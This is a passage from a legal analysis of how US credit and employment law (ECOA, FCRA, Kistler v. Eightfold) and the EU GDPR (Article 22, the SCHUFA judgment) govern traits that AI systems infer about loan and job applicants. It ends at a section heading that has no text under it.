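A section 615(a) notice need not give reasons or identify the entry that hurt her. She depends on ECOA for those, and under the commentary one notice does not replace the other. If late payments on her credit report caused the refusal, the lender must say so. Disclosing that it obtained a report is not enough, and a list of the main factors behind her credit score does not satisfy ECOA either.

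Section 615(b) covers information from third parties other than consumer reporting agencies. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that it applies when a lender refuses consumer credit or charges more for it because of information bearing on matters such as creditworthiness, character or "mode of living". A label like "unstable income" would easily qualify. The lender must tell her that she can make a written request for the reasons within 60 days, and if she does, it must disclose the nature of the information. It need not name the source, so she may learn that the lender had "information about your employment" without learning who sold it. Another rule covers information from a company in the same corporate group.

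Her rights therefore depend on how the lender got the information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) makes the same point about rental history. If she types "between contracts" to the lender's own assistant, she has no rights under section 615, because the information came from her and is in the lender's own files. If a general chatbot sends the lender a summary of her finances with her application, section 615(b) should apply, or section 615(a) if the chatbot company counts as a consumer reporting agency. That last question is central to a pending lawsuit over hiring software.

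These duties are also hard for her to enforce. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), which represents low-income consumers, told a congressional committee that many courts have concluded that Congress removed people's right to sue over missing section 615 notices when it amended the FCRA in 2003. The Federal Reserve listed failures to send these notices among the most common violations it found in 2022 at the banks it examines. NCLC wants Congress to require reasons for refused tenancies and bank accounts too. People refused either now get at most the name of an agency, and only if the decision used a consumer report.

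### The CFPB's circulars on AI

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. Under Circular 2022-03, a lender using a complex algorithm must still give accurate and specific reasons, and cannot excuse itself by arguing that its technology is too complicated to understand.

Circular 2023-03, whose text Compliance Alliance reposted, warned lenders against giving reasons that are "overly broad, vague" and said they must disclose the real factors even if these would surprise people. In one example, which resembles the hypothetical case, an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, and "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. By the same logic, "stability of income" would probably be inadequate if the real factor was a label inferred from a chat, and the lender would have to send something like the labels notice.

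In findings published in January 2025, CFPB examiners described related problems at credit card lenders whose scoring models used large numbers of variables, in some cases more than a thousand. The lenders had not done enough to ensure that the reasons in their notices were correct, and the examiners directed them to test their methods for selecting reasons. The examiners did not name the lenders or report how many applicants had received wrong reasons. The findings do show that conventional models already caused this difficulty, without any language model reading free text.

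Four months later, the CFPB (2025) withdrew many of its guidance documents at once. *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency's list, includes both circulars with the date 12 May 2025. The supervisory findings are not on it, although they never bound lenders in general. LexBlog reports that the CFPB no longer wanted anyone to rely on or enforce the withdrawn documents while it reviewed them. One of its reasons was that it should issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so reduces compliance burdens.

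Lenders had objected that guidance of this kind demanded more than the rules did. *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), by the law firm Venable, explains that some companies saw the documents as mandatory in practice, despite their disclaimers, because ignoring them risked enforcement or bad publicity. In *CFPB withdraws interpretive rules, advisory opinions, policy statements, more*, the trade group America's Credit Unions said it wanted the CFPB to use formal rulemaking, which requires the agency to invite comments first. The lenders' objection has some force, particularly against Circular 2023-03. The commentary lets lenders give "length of residence" as a reason without any explanation, and a lender could fairly ask why using an algorithm should oblige it to say more.

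NCLC replies that the circulars accurately stated what ECOA already required, and that the CFPB withdrew them in bulk without rejecting their reasoning. This is convincing for Circular 2022-03, because the official commentary requires lenders to disclose every principal reason and has no exception for models they cannot interpret. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) still attributes this position to the agency, more than a year after the withdrawal. The reply is weaker for Circular 2023-03, because the dispute is about how much detail counts as "specific". A court could still adopt the circular's reasoning, but a lender that follows the commentary in good faith has a defense under ECOA. The applicant could therefore confidently demand the reasons for the refusal, but would have a much weaker case for being told about the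 chat.

### Changes to Regulation B and the Earnest settlement

The CFPB has since changed Regulation B, though not its rules on notices. The amended rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still has the same provisions on specific reasons. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that the agency now holds that ECOA does not cover disparate impact (when a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group). The agency also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and all but ended for-profit lenders' use of credit programs designed for disadvantaged groups. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use statistical analysis of disparate impact to enforce ECOA.

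This matters for inferred traits because their errors can follow group lines, as when a model took fluent English as a sign that a Nigerian user was American. Someone whose label resulted from such a pattern could previously have argued under federal law that the model disadvantaged a whole group, without proving that her own label was false. The old commentary expressly said that neutral factors in scoring systems could be challenged this way, and the new version omits that sentence. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes. NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). If the plaintiffs lose, an applicant's federal case would depend more heavily on the reasons in her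 own notice.

States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used an AI model in underwriting. One of the model's inputs was the default rate among past students of the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects, and that it had not given some refused applicants accurate reasons. Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on these allegations. The college default rate resembles an inferred trait in that it attributes to an applicant something that is true of other people. An applicant could not correct the rate if it was accurate, and she could dispute its relevance only if she learned from the notice that Earnest had used it.

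## Kistler v. Eightfold and the accuracy rights in US credit reporting law

A borrower who is refused credit can demand reasons from the lender, but no general federal law requires employers to explain why they rejected an applicant. An applicant who thinks hiring software misjudged her may be able to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), but its special protections for job applicants apply only if the employer used a consumer report. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a proposed class action that two applicants filed in January 2026, may settle whether the scores and labels in AI hiring software count as consumer reports.

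### What the two applicants allege

Eightfold supplies hiring software to Microsoft, PayPal and many other large employers. Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through web pages with Eightfold's name in the address. Sruti Bhaumik applied to Microsoft for a job managing work on responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither woman got an interview. They sued Eightfold but not the employers.

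Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) draws on a post by one of Eightfold's engineers to describe how the company scores applicants. A language model first compares the job description with the applicant's CV to find similar abilities behind different job titles. The system then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles and their resemblance to high-performing employees who have held the job. Another model, trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, combines these features into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. Recruiters see the applicants ranked by score and, according to the plaintiffs, often discard the lowest-ranked without looking at them.

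The profiles also contain inferred traits. *AI Hiring Firm Used By Microsoft And Other Fortune 500 Companies Sued* (Allwork.Space, 2026), a republished Reuters report, gives "team player" and "introvert" as examples from the lawsuit, along with a ranking of the applicant's "quality of education". Eightfold's privacy policy, as the plaintiffs quote it, lists inferences about a person's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes among the data the company uses. *System, method, and computer program for automatically predicting the job candidates* (Garg and Kacholia, 2020), an Eightfold patent, covers profiles that include a personality assessment and data from the candidate's social network page. A patent shows only what a company might build, and Eightfold disputes part of the plaintiffs' account. *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft* (Kulp, 2026) quotes an Eightfold spokesperson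 as saying that the company does not "scrape social media and the like" and uses only data that candidates share on purpose or that customers provide.

The allegations concern CVs and online profiles rather than chat data, but "introvert" is an inferred trait, like "possible depression", and the applicant is no more likely to know about it.

The plaintiffs say that Eightfold should have made each employer promise to tell applicants about the report in a separate document, get their permission, and show them a copy before rejecting them because of it. They say Eightfold obtained no such promises and gave employers no summary of applicants' rights to pass on. The federal claim rests on these omissions, not on any particular false entry, which the plaintiffs could hardly identify. They plead many of their claims about their own files "upon information and belief", meaning they cannot yet confirm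 them. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, and the proposed class covers everyone in the United States whom the tools evaluated.

### Whether Eightfold is a reporting agency or a software supplier

The case depends on two definitions in the Act that refer to each other. A consumer report is a communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. It must also be used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or certain other purposes. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee or as a nonprofit cooperative, regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information about people to provide consumer reports to third parties.

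"Introvert" describes a personal characteristic, and employers use the profiles to choose whom to interview. The remaining question is whether Eightfold is an agency. The word "or" in "assembling or evaluating" helps the plaintiffs, because a company that gathers nothing itself might still qualify by evaluating what others have gathered.

Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argued that the Act does not cover software that analyzes information applicants provide, for employers' internal use. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarizes a further brief in July, in which Eightfold added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports. By then the case had moved from state court to the federal court for Northern California,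 where Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists it. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. At this stage the judge must assume that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true, so Eightfold cannot win the motion just by denying the allegations about outside data.

Eightfold's legal argument is stronger than its factual denials. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the western states, whose rulings bind the judge in *Kistler*, decided *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae*. Fannie Mae, a mortgage finance company, licensed underwriting software to lenders, and the software had wrongly reported that a couple had been through a foreclosure. The court held that the lenders assembled and evaluated the information when they used the software, just as the user of any tool, rather than its maker, does the work. It also held that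 Fannie Mae's purpose was to help itself buy mortgages, not to furnish reports. An employer that runs Eightfold's software on its own applicants looks much like those lenders.

The plaintiffs' best reply is that Eightfold supplies information as well as a tool. They say its privacy policy lists LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub as sources for candidate profiles, and that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it again when they apply elsewhere. The CFPB took a similar view in Circular 2024-06, on background dossiers and algorithmic scores for workers. It reasoned that a company could be "assembling or evaluating" if the scores it provides to an employer draw on data beyond what that employer supplied, such as public data or other customers' records. The CFPB even suggested that collecting consumer data to train a scoring algorithm could be enough.

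The reasoning about outside data is easier to defend, because a profile that combines an applicant's CV with her GitHub page resembles a traditional background check. Training data mostly describes other people, and treating every company that trains a model on it as a reporting agency would extend the law to a lot of ordinary software. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, as FindLaw notes, so the plaintiffs cannot rely on it as current guidance, though a court may still find its reasoning persuasive.

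The law firm ZwillGen notes that if applicants supply most of the inputs, a court may see them as controlling what the algorithm screens, which would weaken the plaintiffs' case. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that the suit asks courts to stretch old laws to cover a problem that legislators should handle. The Act's age alone is a weak objection, since its drafters worried about computers. The plaintiffs quote a warning, from the 1970 debate, about people being reduced to "blips" in "a stolid and unthinking machine". The question is whether Congress meant to regulate companies that sell such machines or only those that sell the machines' output. That question does not arise in *Mobley v. Workday*, which challenges another vendor's tools under discrimination law.

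### When a company reports its own dealings with a person

The Act excludes any report that contains information solely about "transactions or experiences" between the person and whoever makes the report. For example, a shop can tell a bank that a customer paid late without becoming a reporting agency. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) raises this exclusion as an issue in *Kistler*. Because of the word "solely", Eightfold would have difficulty relying on the exclusion if it does use outside sources. It would also have difficulty because its Match Score calculation draws on the careers of other people.

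The closest earlier case, *Sweet v. LinkedIn* (2015), went against the applicants. It was heard in the same federal district and concerned a search feature that LinkedIn sold to subscribers. The feature listed people who had worked at the same company as a job applicant at the same time, so that an employer could ask them about the applicant. Tracee Sweet said an employer told her she was hired, then changed its mind after checking references it found this way.

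The judge dismissed the claim for three reasons. LinkedIn's information about work histories came solely from its dealings with the people concerned. LinkedIn gathered it to share it as those people wished, not to furnish reports. A list of former colleagues also contained nothing about the applicant's character or eligibility, only the names of people to ask. The ruling does not bind the judge in *Kistler*, and the last reason does not fit Eightfold, which rates and ranks applicants. The first two are more relevant to chat data. A chatbot company could argue that everything it knows about a user came from its dealings with her, but it could not plausibly argue that she told it about her sleep because she wanted employers to know.

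### The copy an employer must send first

If Eightfold's profiles are consumer reports, section 604(b) gives job applicants rights before a decision is made, while a refused borrower gets only a notice afterwards. An employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and get her written permission. Before it rejects her even partly because of the report, it must send her a copy and a summary of her rights.

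An applicant with a copy of the report could see the label "introvert" while the job was still open and object that her last three managers had put her in charge of client meetings. However, the Act sets no minimum waiting period and does not require the employer to reconsider. It also does not require the employer to give reasons, so she would have to guess whether the label or her university's ranking had counted against her.

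The rule was also written with individual background checks in mind, which employers usually run on the few people they want to hire. Eightfold's software ranks everyone who applies. The plaintiffs treat a low ranking as an adverse action, so on their theory an employer with 2,000 applicants might owe nearly all of them a copy of their report before rejecting them. Employers will call this unworkable, but sending a report that already exists as a file costs little, and an employer that reads only the top 50 applications has rejected the other 1,950 because of their scores.

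### What the applicant can see in her file

Section 609 lets people ask a reporting agency for all the information in their file and its sources. An applicant who suspected that a label came from a chat could check the list of sources. But the section does not require the agency to disclose "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". A separate provision gives people access to their credit scores, though not to other predictors. Colorado's new law on automated decisions similarly excludes predictions from its right to correction.

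Eightfold has described its Match Score as an AI model that "predicts the match" between a candidate and a job, so the score would probably fall within the exception. The label "introvert" is harder to classify because it reads as a description, but the software may use it only to predict how someone will perform. A vendor that wanted to disclose less could rename "unstable income" as "income stability score" so that the exception appeared to apply.

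The exception limits only what an agency must disclose under that one paragraph of section 609, and section 604(b) has no equivalent. On a literal reading, an employer that received a report with a Match Score of 2.5 and a label must include both in the copy it sends the applicant, even though the vendor could leave the score out of the file it shows her. No court seems to have decided this for AI hiring scores. Pauline Kim, a professor of employment law whom Kulp interviewed, expects that even a win for the plaintiffs would bring "only limited transparency", because Congress wrote the Act in an earlier era.

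### Can an inferred trait be inaccurate?

Section 607(b) requires a reporting agency to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" of the information it reports about a person. An agency does not break this rule merely by making a mistake, but a person who sues generally has to show that it made one. This is straightforward if the agency mixed up two people with the same name, but it is much less clear how to show that a model's inference is mistaken.

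Several federal appeals courts now ask whether the alleged error is "objectively and readily verifiable". The appeals court in New York applied this test twice in 2023. In *Mader v. Experian*, a man complained that Experian still listed a student loan after his bankruptcy. Whether the bankruptcy had cancelled that type of loan was an unsettled legal question, so the court held that the entry was not inaccurate under the Act. In *Sessa v. Trans Union*, a woman who had leased a car complained that her report listed the price of buying it at the end of the lease as a debt, although she had no obligation to buy it. The lower court had dismissed this as a legal dispute, but the appeals court sent the case back because the test applies to legal and factual disputes alike. Appeals courts for parts of the Southeast and the mid-Atlantic adopted the same test in 2024 and 2025 for claims against companies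 that supply data to the agencies.

None of these cases involved an inferred trait, but the test is easy to apply to one.

| Entry in the file | What could show that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| "Typed 'between contracts' on 3 March" | The chat log |
| "Income varied by over 25% a month in the past year" | Invoices or bank statements |
| "Unstable income" | Invoices, but only if the agency has defined "unstable" |
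| "Possible depression" | Perhaps nothing |
| "Introvert" | A personality test, which relies on her own answers |
| "Match Score 2.5" | A rerun of the same inputs through the correct software |

The second and third entries may come from the same evidence and lead to the same refusal. The vaguer one is safer for the agency, because a court would have to decide what "unstable" means before it could find the entry false. The test therefore gives agencies a reason to use vague labels, although a precise label is more useful to a lender and fairer to the applicant.

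Wording such as "possible" gives a company less protection than it might seem. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the credit bureau TransUnion had marked people's reports as a "potential match" to a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals after comparing only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of it. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was at worst misleading, since the names did match. The jury found that TransUnion had not followed reasonable procedures, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that this kind of misleading statement could harm people enough for them to sue. That ruling concerned only who may bring a case. Ramirez's date of birth would also have shown that he was not the man on the list, while the applicant with "possible depression" has no comparable proof.

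*Ramirez* also limited who can sue. Of the 8,185 class members, only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could recover damages for the false alerts. Someone whose label never left the company's database would have difficulty suing in federal court.

### Scores that the company itself calculated wrongly

A system's output can also be wrong by the system's own standards. For about three weeks in 2022, a coding error caused the credit bureau Equifax to send lenders wrong credit scores. Equifax said at the time that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had changed by 25 points or more. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over the error, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*.

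Equifax had earlier argued that it could reasonably read section 607(b) as not applying to credit scores. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the judge let the claim go ahead, noting that the cases Equifax cited involved scores that an agency had reported correctly but that were allegedly misleading. A settlement decides no legal question, so the case does not establish that every score must be accurate. But it makes the argument easier for a person whose score differs from what the company's own formula should have given. Equifax could check the scores by running the same data through corrected code, without anyone having to decide what the borrowers were really like.

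Eightfold's model could work as its designers intended and still score Kistler 2.5 when she would have been excellent at the job. The prediction would be wrong, but the statement "Our model scored her 2.5" would still be true. Nobody can check the prediction against her performance, because PayPal did not hire her.

Some systems do not give stable answers. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. Suppose a vendor's system gives one CV 2.5 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday. Neither run contains a bug, so a correction like Equifax's is not available. An applicant could still argue that a vendor that knows how far the runs differ, but reports only one when it could easily average ten, has not followed reasonable procedures for maximum possible accuracy.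 Because she would be challenging the procedure, which section 607(b) regulates, she would not have to prove what her "true" score is. A court that insists on proof of a specific inaccuracy first might still dismiss her claim.

The same obstacle applies to labels for rare traits. In the earlier invented example of a health flag, 95 of the 140 flagged applicants do not have the trait. An agency that knew this and reported the flag as fact would struggle to defend its procedures as reasonable. But each flagged applicant would still have to prove that she was one of the 95. Reporting the flag as "32% likely" would remove most of the inaccuracy, but it would not help any of them get the loan.

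### Disputing the label

Section 611 looks more promising for an applicant who cannot prove that a label is wrong. If she disputes the completeness or accuracy of an item in her file, the agency must reinvestigate free of charge, normally within 30 days. It must then correct or delete anything that it finds inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify. Read literally, the last condition puts the burden on the agency, so it should delete the label "introvert" if it cannot verify that she is one.

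In practice, an agency often verifies an item by asking whoever supplied it whether it matches their records. When the supplier is a model, the agency might rerun it, get "introvert" again and call the item verified, although the model may only have repeated its mistake. The Act requires a reasonable reinvestigation, and a court could well decide that rerunning the model is not enough. But the appeals court for the western states held in *Carvalho v. Equifax* (2010) that a person who sues over a poor reinvestigation must first show that the item was inaccurate. An applicant with an unverifiable label thus has a right to have it deleted but little prospect of enforcing that right in those states, unless she can also meet the test from *Mader* and *Sessa*.

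Ordinary debts are easier to dispute than inferred traits. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose credit report listed a growing card balance after the issuer had credited the fees and interest back to her. She said that three agencies had failed to reinvestigate properly, and the court refused to dismiss her claim. She could point to the issuer's credits as evidence. For an inferred trait, the equivalent evidence would be the messages behind it and some account of how the system got from them to the label.

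If the agency keeps the label, she can add a short statement, which later reports must include or summarize. The agency may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it. A loan officer who reads "I have a signed twelve-month contract from April" might change their mind, but the statement would have no effect on the output of a scoring model that takes only the label as input.

### The same label in different hands

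These rules have odd results for chat data because they depend more on who holds the label than on whether it is true. Suppose three companies each infer "unstable income" from the same woman's messages.

The first is a chatbot company that regularly sells such labels to lenders for use in loan decisions. It may well be a consumer reporting agency, because it evaluates information on people for a fee and expects lenders to use the result to judge eligibility. If so, the woman could learn the company's name from the lender's notice, ask for her file and dispute the label. The company's best defense would be the exclusion for its own transactions or experiences, and it could cite *Sweet* in support. She could answer that "she typed 'between contracts' on 3 March" describes an experience the company had with her, whereas "unstable income" is a claim about her life outside the conversation. Her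 reading seems better because the exclusion covers information "solely" about dealings between her and the company, but a court could treat a conclusion drawn only from those dealings as part of them. A company that sold the same label purely for advertising would probably stay outside the Act, at least until it had reason to expect that buyers were using it to judge applications.

The second company keeps the label and acts on it, perhaps by refusing her one of its own financial products. Because it doesn't give the label to a third party, there is no consumer report, and sections 607(b), 609 and 611 do not apply, even if she can prove the label is false. She can demand the reasons under ECOA if the product is credit, but otherwise she may get nothing under either law. Passing the label to a sister company would not necessarily help her, because the Act also excludes much of the sharing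 within a corporate group.

The third company is a lender that analyzes conversations with its own assistant, as in the hypothetical case. It is in the same position as the second company, and the woman depends on its adverse action notice. She would have more rights if the lender reported the label to a credit bureau. The bureau would have to reinvestigate if she disputed the label, and the lender would have to investigate once the bureau passed the dispute on. She might also have more rights if the lender hired an outside vendor to read the chats, but that would depend on the same question as in Kistler's case. A vendor that only ran software on the lender's transcripts could cite *Zabriskie* to argue that it isn't a reporting agency, but one that added what it knew about her from other customers would look much more like a reporting agency. She would usually have no way to tell which kind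 of vendor had read her messages.

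## The SCHUFA judgment and Article 22 of the GDPR

A person's rights over a label such as "unstable income" depend largely on which company holds it in the United States, and more on how the decision was made in the European Union. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, whether a lender, a credit bureau or a chatbot company makes them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted "decision" so broadly that an inferred trait may sometimes count as one.

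### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22(1) covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. These include decisions based on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as health, reliability or economic situation. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the hypothetical loan applicant is covered if no human took part in the decision. Showing someone an advertisement for hiking boots usually falls outside the article because the effect isn't significant enough.

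Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, which could mean that they must object or that the decisions are unlawful from the start. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note on the 2023 judgment by the law firm Bristows, explains that the court chose the second reading. This helps the applicant because she does not know about the model and so cannot object to it.

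The second paragraph has three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if:

- this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

A lender would most naturally rely on the contract exception, but it may find it difficult to show that automation is "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities took the view in 2018 guidelines that automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A lender with 50,000 online applications a month could argue that its staff cannot read them all, but that argument would be hard to make with 200.

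Under the third paragraph, a company that relies on contract or consent must also offer safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, state one's point of view and contest the decision. According to the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. The applicant could submit her signed contract, and someone would have to consider it. The lender normally has a month to respond. However, the GDPR sets no standard for when the reviewer must reverse a decision, so a lender whose reviewer reads the contract and still refuses her has probably complied.

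### The score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the resulting score to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a person known in court as OQ after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, OQ asked for the logic behind the score and for the erasure of data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, and OQ sued the authority in Wiesbaden. The court there asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

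The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The judges reasoned that the term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. The score was plainly profiling, and it had significant effects because a poor one led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* adds that people at the banks may have been involved, but that this made no difference because they followed the scores. The authentic German text of the ruling uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively" than to "strongly".

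The court also wanted to close a gap. If the score were only preparation for the lender's decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The lender would have to provide it but could not, because it knew the score but not how SCHUFA had calculated it. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty on the company that has the information. A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, addressed how much that company must disclose.

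The ruling is awkward for credit bureaus because whether a score counts as a decision or only as information may depend on which lender buys it. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers regarded the score as important but not decisive on its own. That may be true, but lenders and bureaus both have reason to say so, and a borrower who is refused cannot check.

According to Michalsons, a law firm, the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring. The CJEU had already expressed serious doubts that this exemption was compatible with EU law. In 2024 the German government proposed a replacement that would have barred scoring companies from using special category data or data from social networks, but parliament's term ended before it passed the bill.

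### A label that a chatbot company passes on

Suppose a chatbot company infers "unstable income" from a loan applicant's messages and sends the label to her lender. Unlike SCHUFA, the company isn't a credit bureau, and its label isn't a probability, but these differences probably matter little. The court mentioned credit agencies and probability values because the Wiesbaden court had asked about them, and its reasoning would apply to other profiling with similar effects.

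The weight given to the label matters more, since SCHUFA's score summed up a borrower's creditworthiness, whereas "unstable income" is one input among several. In the earlier invented example, correcting the income label would have reversed the refusal, so the label was decisive for that borrower. But the court relied on how banks generally treated poor scores, not on one borrower's result.

A lender could measure how strongly it generally draws on the label by rerunning refused applications without it. Suppose it refused 600 people who had the label. If 540 of them pass without it, the lender draws strongly on the label. If only 30 pass, the chatbot company can reasonably argue that its label is not a decision, although it was decisive for those 30. The court set no threshold. Only the lender has the data to run this test, but a data protection authority can order it to hand over the relevant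 information.

If the label counts as a decision, the chatbot company needs its own exception under Article 22. The contract exception fits badly, because the applicant's contract with the company is for a chatbot, not a loan. Unless some law authorised the practice, the company would need her explicit consent to make and pass on the label, which few people would knowingly give. The judgment could therefore do more to prevent a trade in such labels than to help people contest them. If she did consent, she can contest the label with the company that holds the messages it was based on.

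The rules for outside vendors are also simpler under the GDPR than under US credit reporting law. A vendor that only runs software on the lender's transcripts normally acts on the lender's behalf, and the lender remains responsible.

| Arrangement | Solely automated? | Who must comply with Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot company sends the label, and the lender nearly always refuses people who have it | Probably, and the label itself is a decision | The chatbot company, and the lender too if its refusal is automatic |
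| A vendor's model labels the lender's transcripts, and software refuses the loan | Yes | The lender |
| A loan officer reads the model's summary and nearly always follows it | Probably | The lender |
| A loan officer reads the transcript and sometimes overrules the model | Probably not | Nobody, though the rest of the GDPR applies |

### The loan officer who reads a summary

The word "solely" gives lenders an incentive to add a person at the end of the process. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by barristers, describes the word as a long-standing concern. Under the 2018 guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Someone who routinely applies a model's output without any real influence on the result does not count as involved. Oversight must be meaningful and carried out by someone who has the authority and competence to change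 the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

A conscientious officer with full authority to approve a loan could still fail this test if her screen shows only "unstable income, possible depression, recommend refusal". She cannot see that the applicant typed "between contracts", so she cannot tell that "unstable income" is an exaggeration. Giving her the transcript would do more to make the review meaningful than giving her more authority.

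Courts have also examined how much influence staff had on a decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's highest administrative court applied it to an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. The public employment service argued that its advisers made the final decisions. The court held that this was not decisive and sent the case back for findings on how far the estimate determined what the advisers did.

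A high rate of agreement is weak evidence by itself. An officer who follows 390 of 400 recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or the model may usually be right. Better evidence would be how long she spends on each file, whether she opens the transcript, and whether she catches plainly wrong labels.

If a person is genuinely involved in refusing an application, the refusal falls outside Article 22 and the applicant cannot contest it under that article. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, partly fills this gap. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing, even in part, the consumer can request human intervention, which includes an explanation, a chance to give her view and a review of the decision. The directive also bars lenders from using special category data in the assessment. It generally covers consumer loans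 of up to €100,000, so it does not help with mortgages or job applications.

### How "possible depression" becomes health data

Under Article 22(4), even if one of the three exceptions applies, a company may not base the decision on special category data unless the person has given explicit consent or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The applicant never told the lender about any illness, but three CJEU rulings make it difficult for the lender to argue that it therefore holds only a guess and no health data.

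The first, C-184/20 from August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian official who refused to file a declaration of interests. The national ethics commission would have published parts of it online, including his partner's name. A name is not special category data, but readers could work out his sexual orientation from it. The court held that the strict rules on special category data cover data that can reveal a sensitive trait through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". A language model that infers "possible depression" from "sleeping badly" performs such an operation and records the result.

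If the lender objects that the label could be false, the applicant can deny that she is depressed and still insist that the label is health data about her. In July 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

Calling the inference "possible" does not help the lender either. In October 2024 the court ruled in a case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. It held that customers' orders were health data even when the medicines needed no prescription and it was only probable that the customers would take them themselves. The court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had recommended a narrower reading because people also buy medicines for others.

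Szpunar's concern is reasonable, because if a probable deduction is enough, much ordinary data becomes sensitive, including a late-night message or a remark about a new baby. The broad reading is easiest to defend where a company has drawn the inference itself, as with the label. It is harder to apply to the transcript, because perhaps no one has ever deduced anything from it. But in the Meta case the court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A lender that stores full chats risks this with each applicant who mentions her health.

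The GDPR's Article 9 ban on processing health data applies whether or not the processing is automated. The lender needs a special justification, usually explicit consent, to record "possible depression" even if a loan officer makes the whole decision by hand. The applicant can therefore rely on Article 9 however the lender arranges its review.

Challenging the health label may not get her the loan. In the invented example, deleting the label did not raise her score enough, so even if the lender broke the law by using it, the lender could still have refused her without it. The label that decided her case, "unstable income", is ordinary personal data with weaker protection. The lender could also stop producing health labels and have the model generate a single "reliability" score from the same chat. Her remark about sleep might still lower that score, but nobody could deduce anything about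 her health from a reliability score of 61, and it is unclear whether the court's test would cover such a score.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

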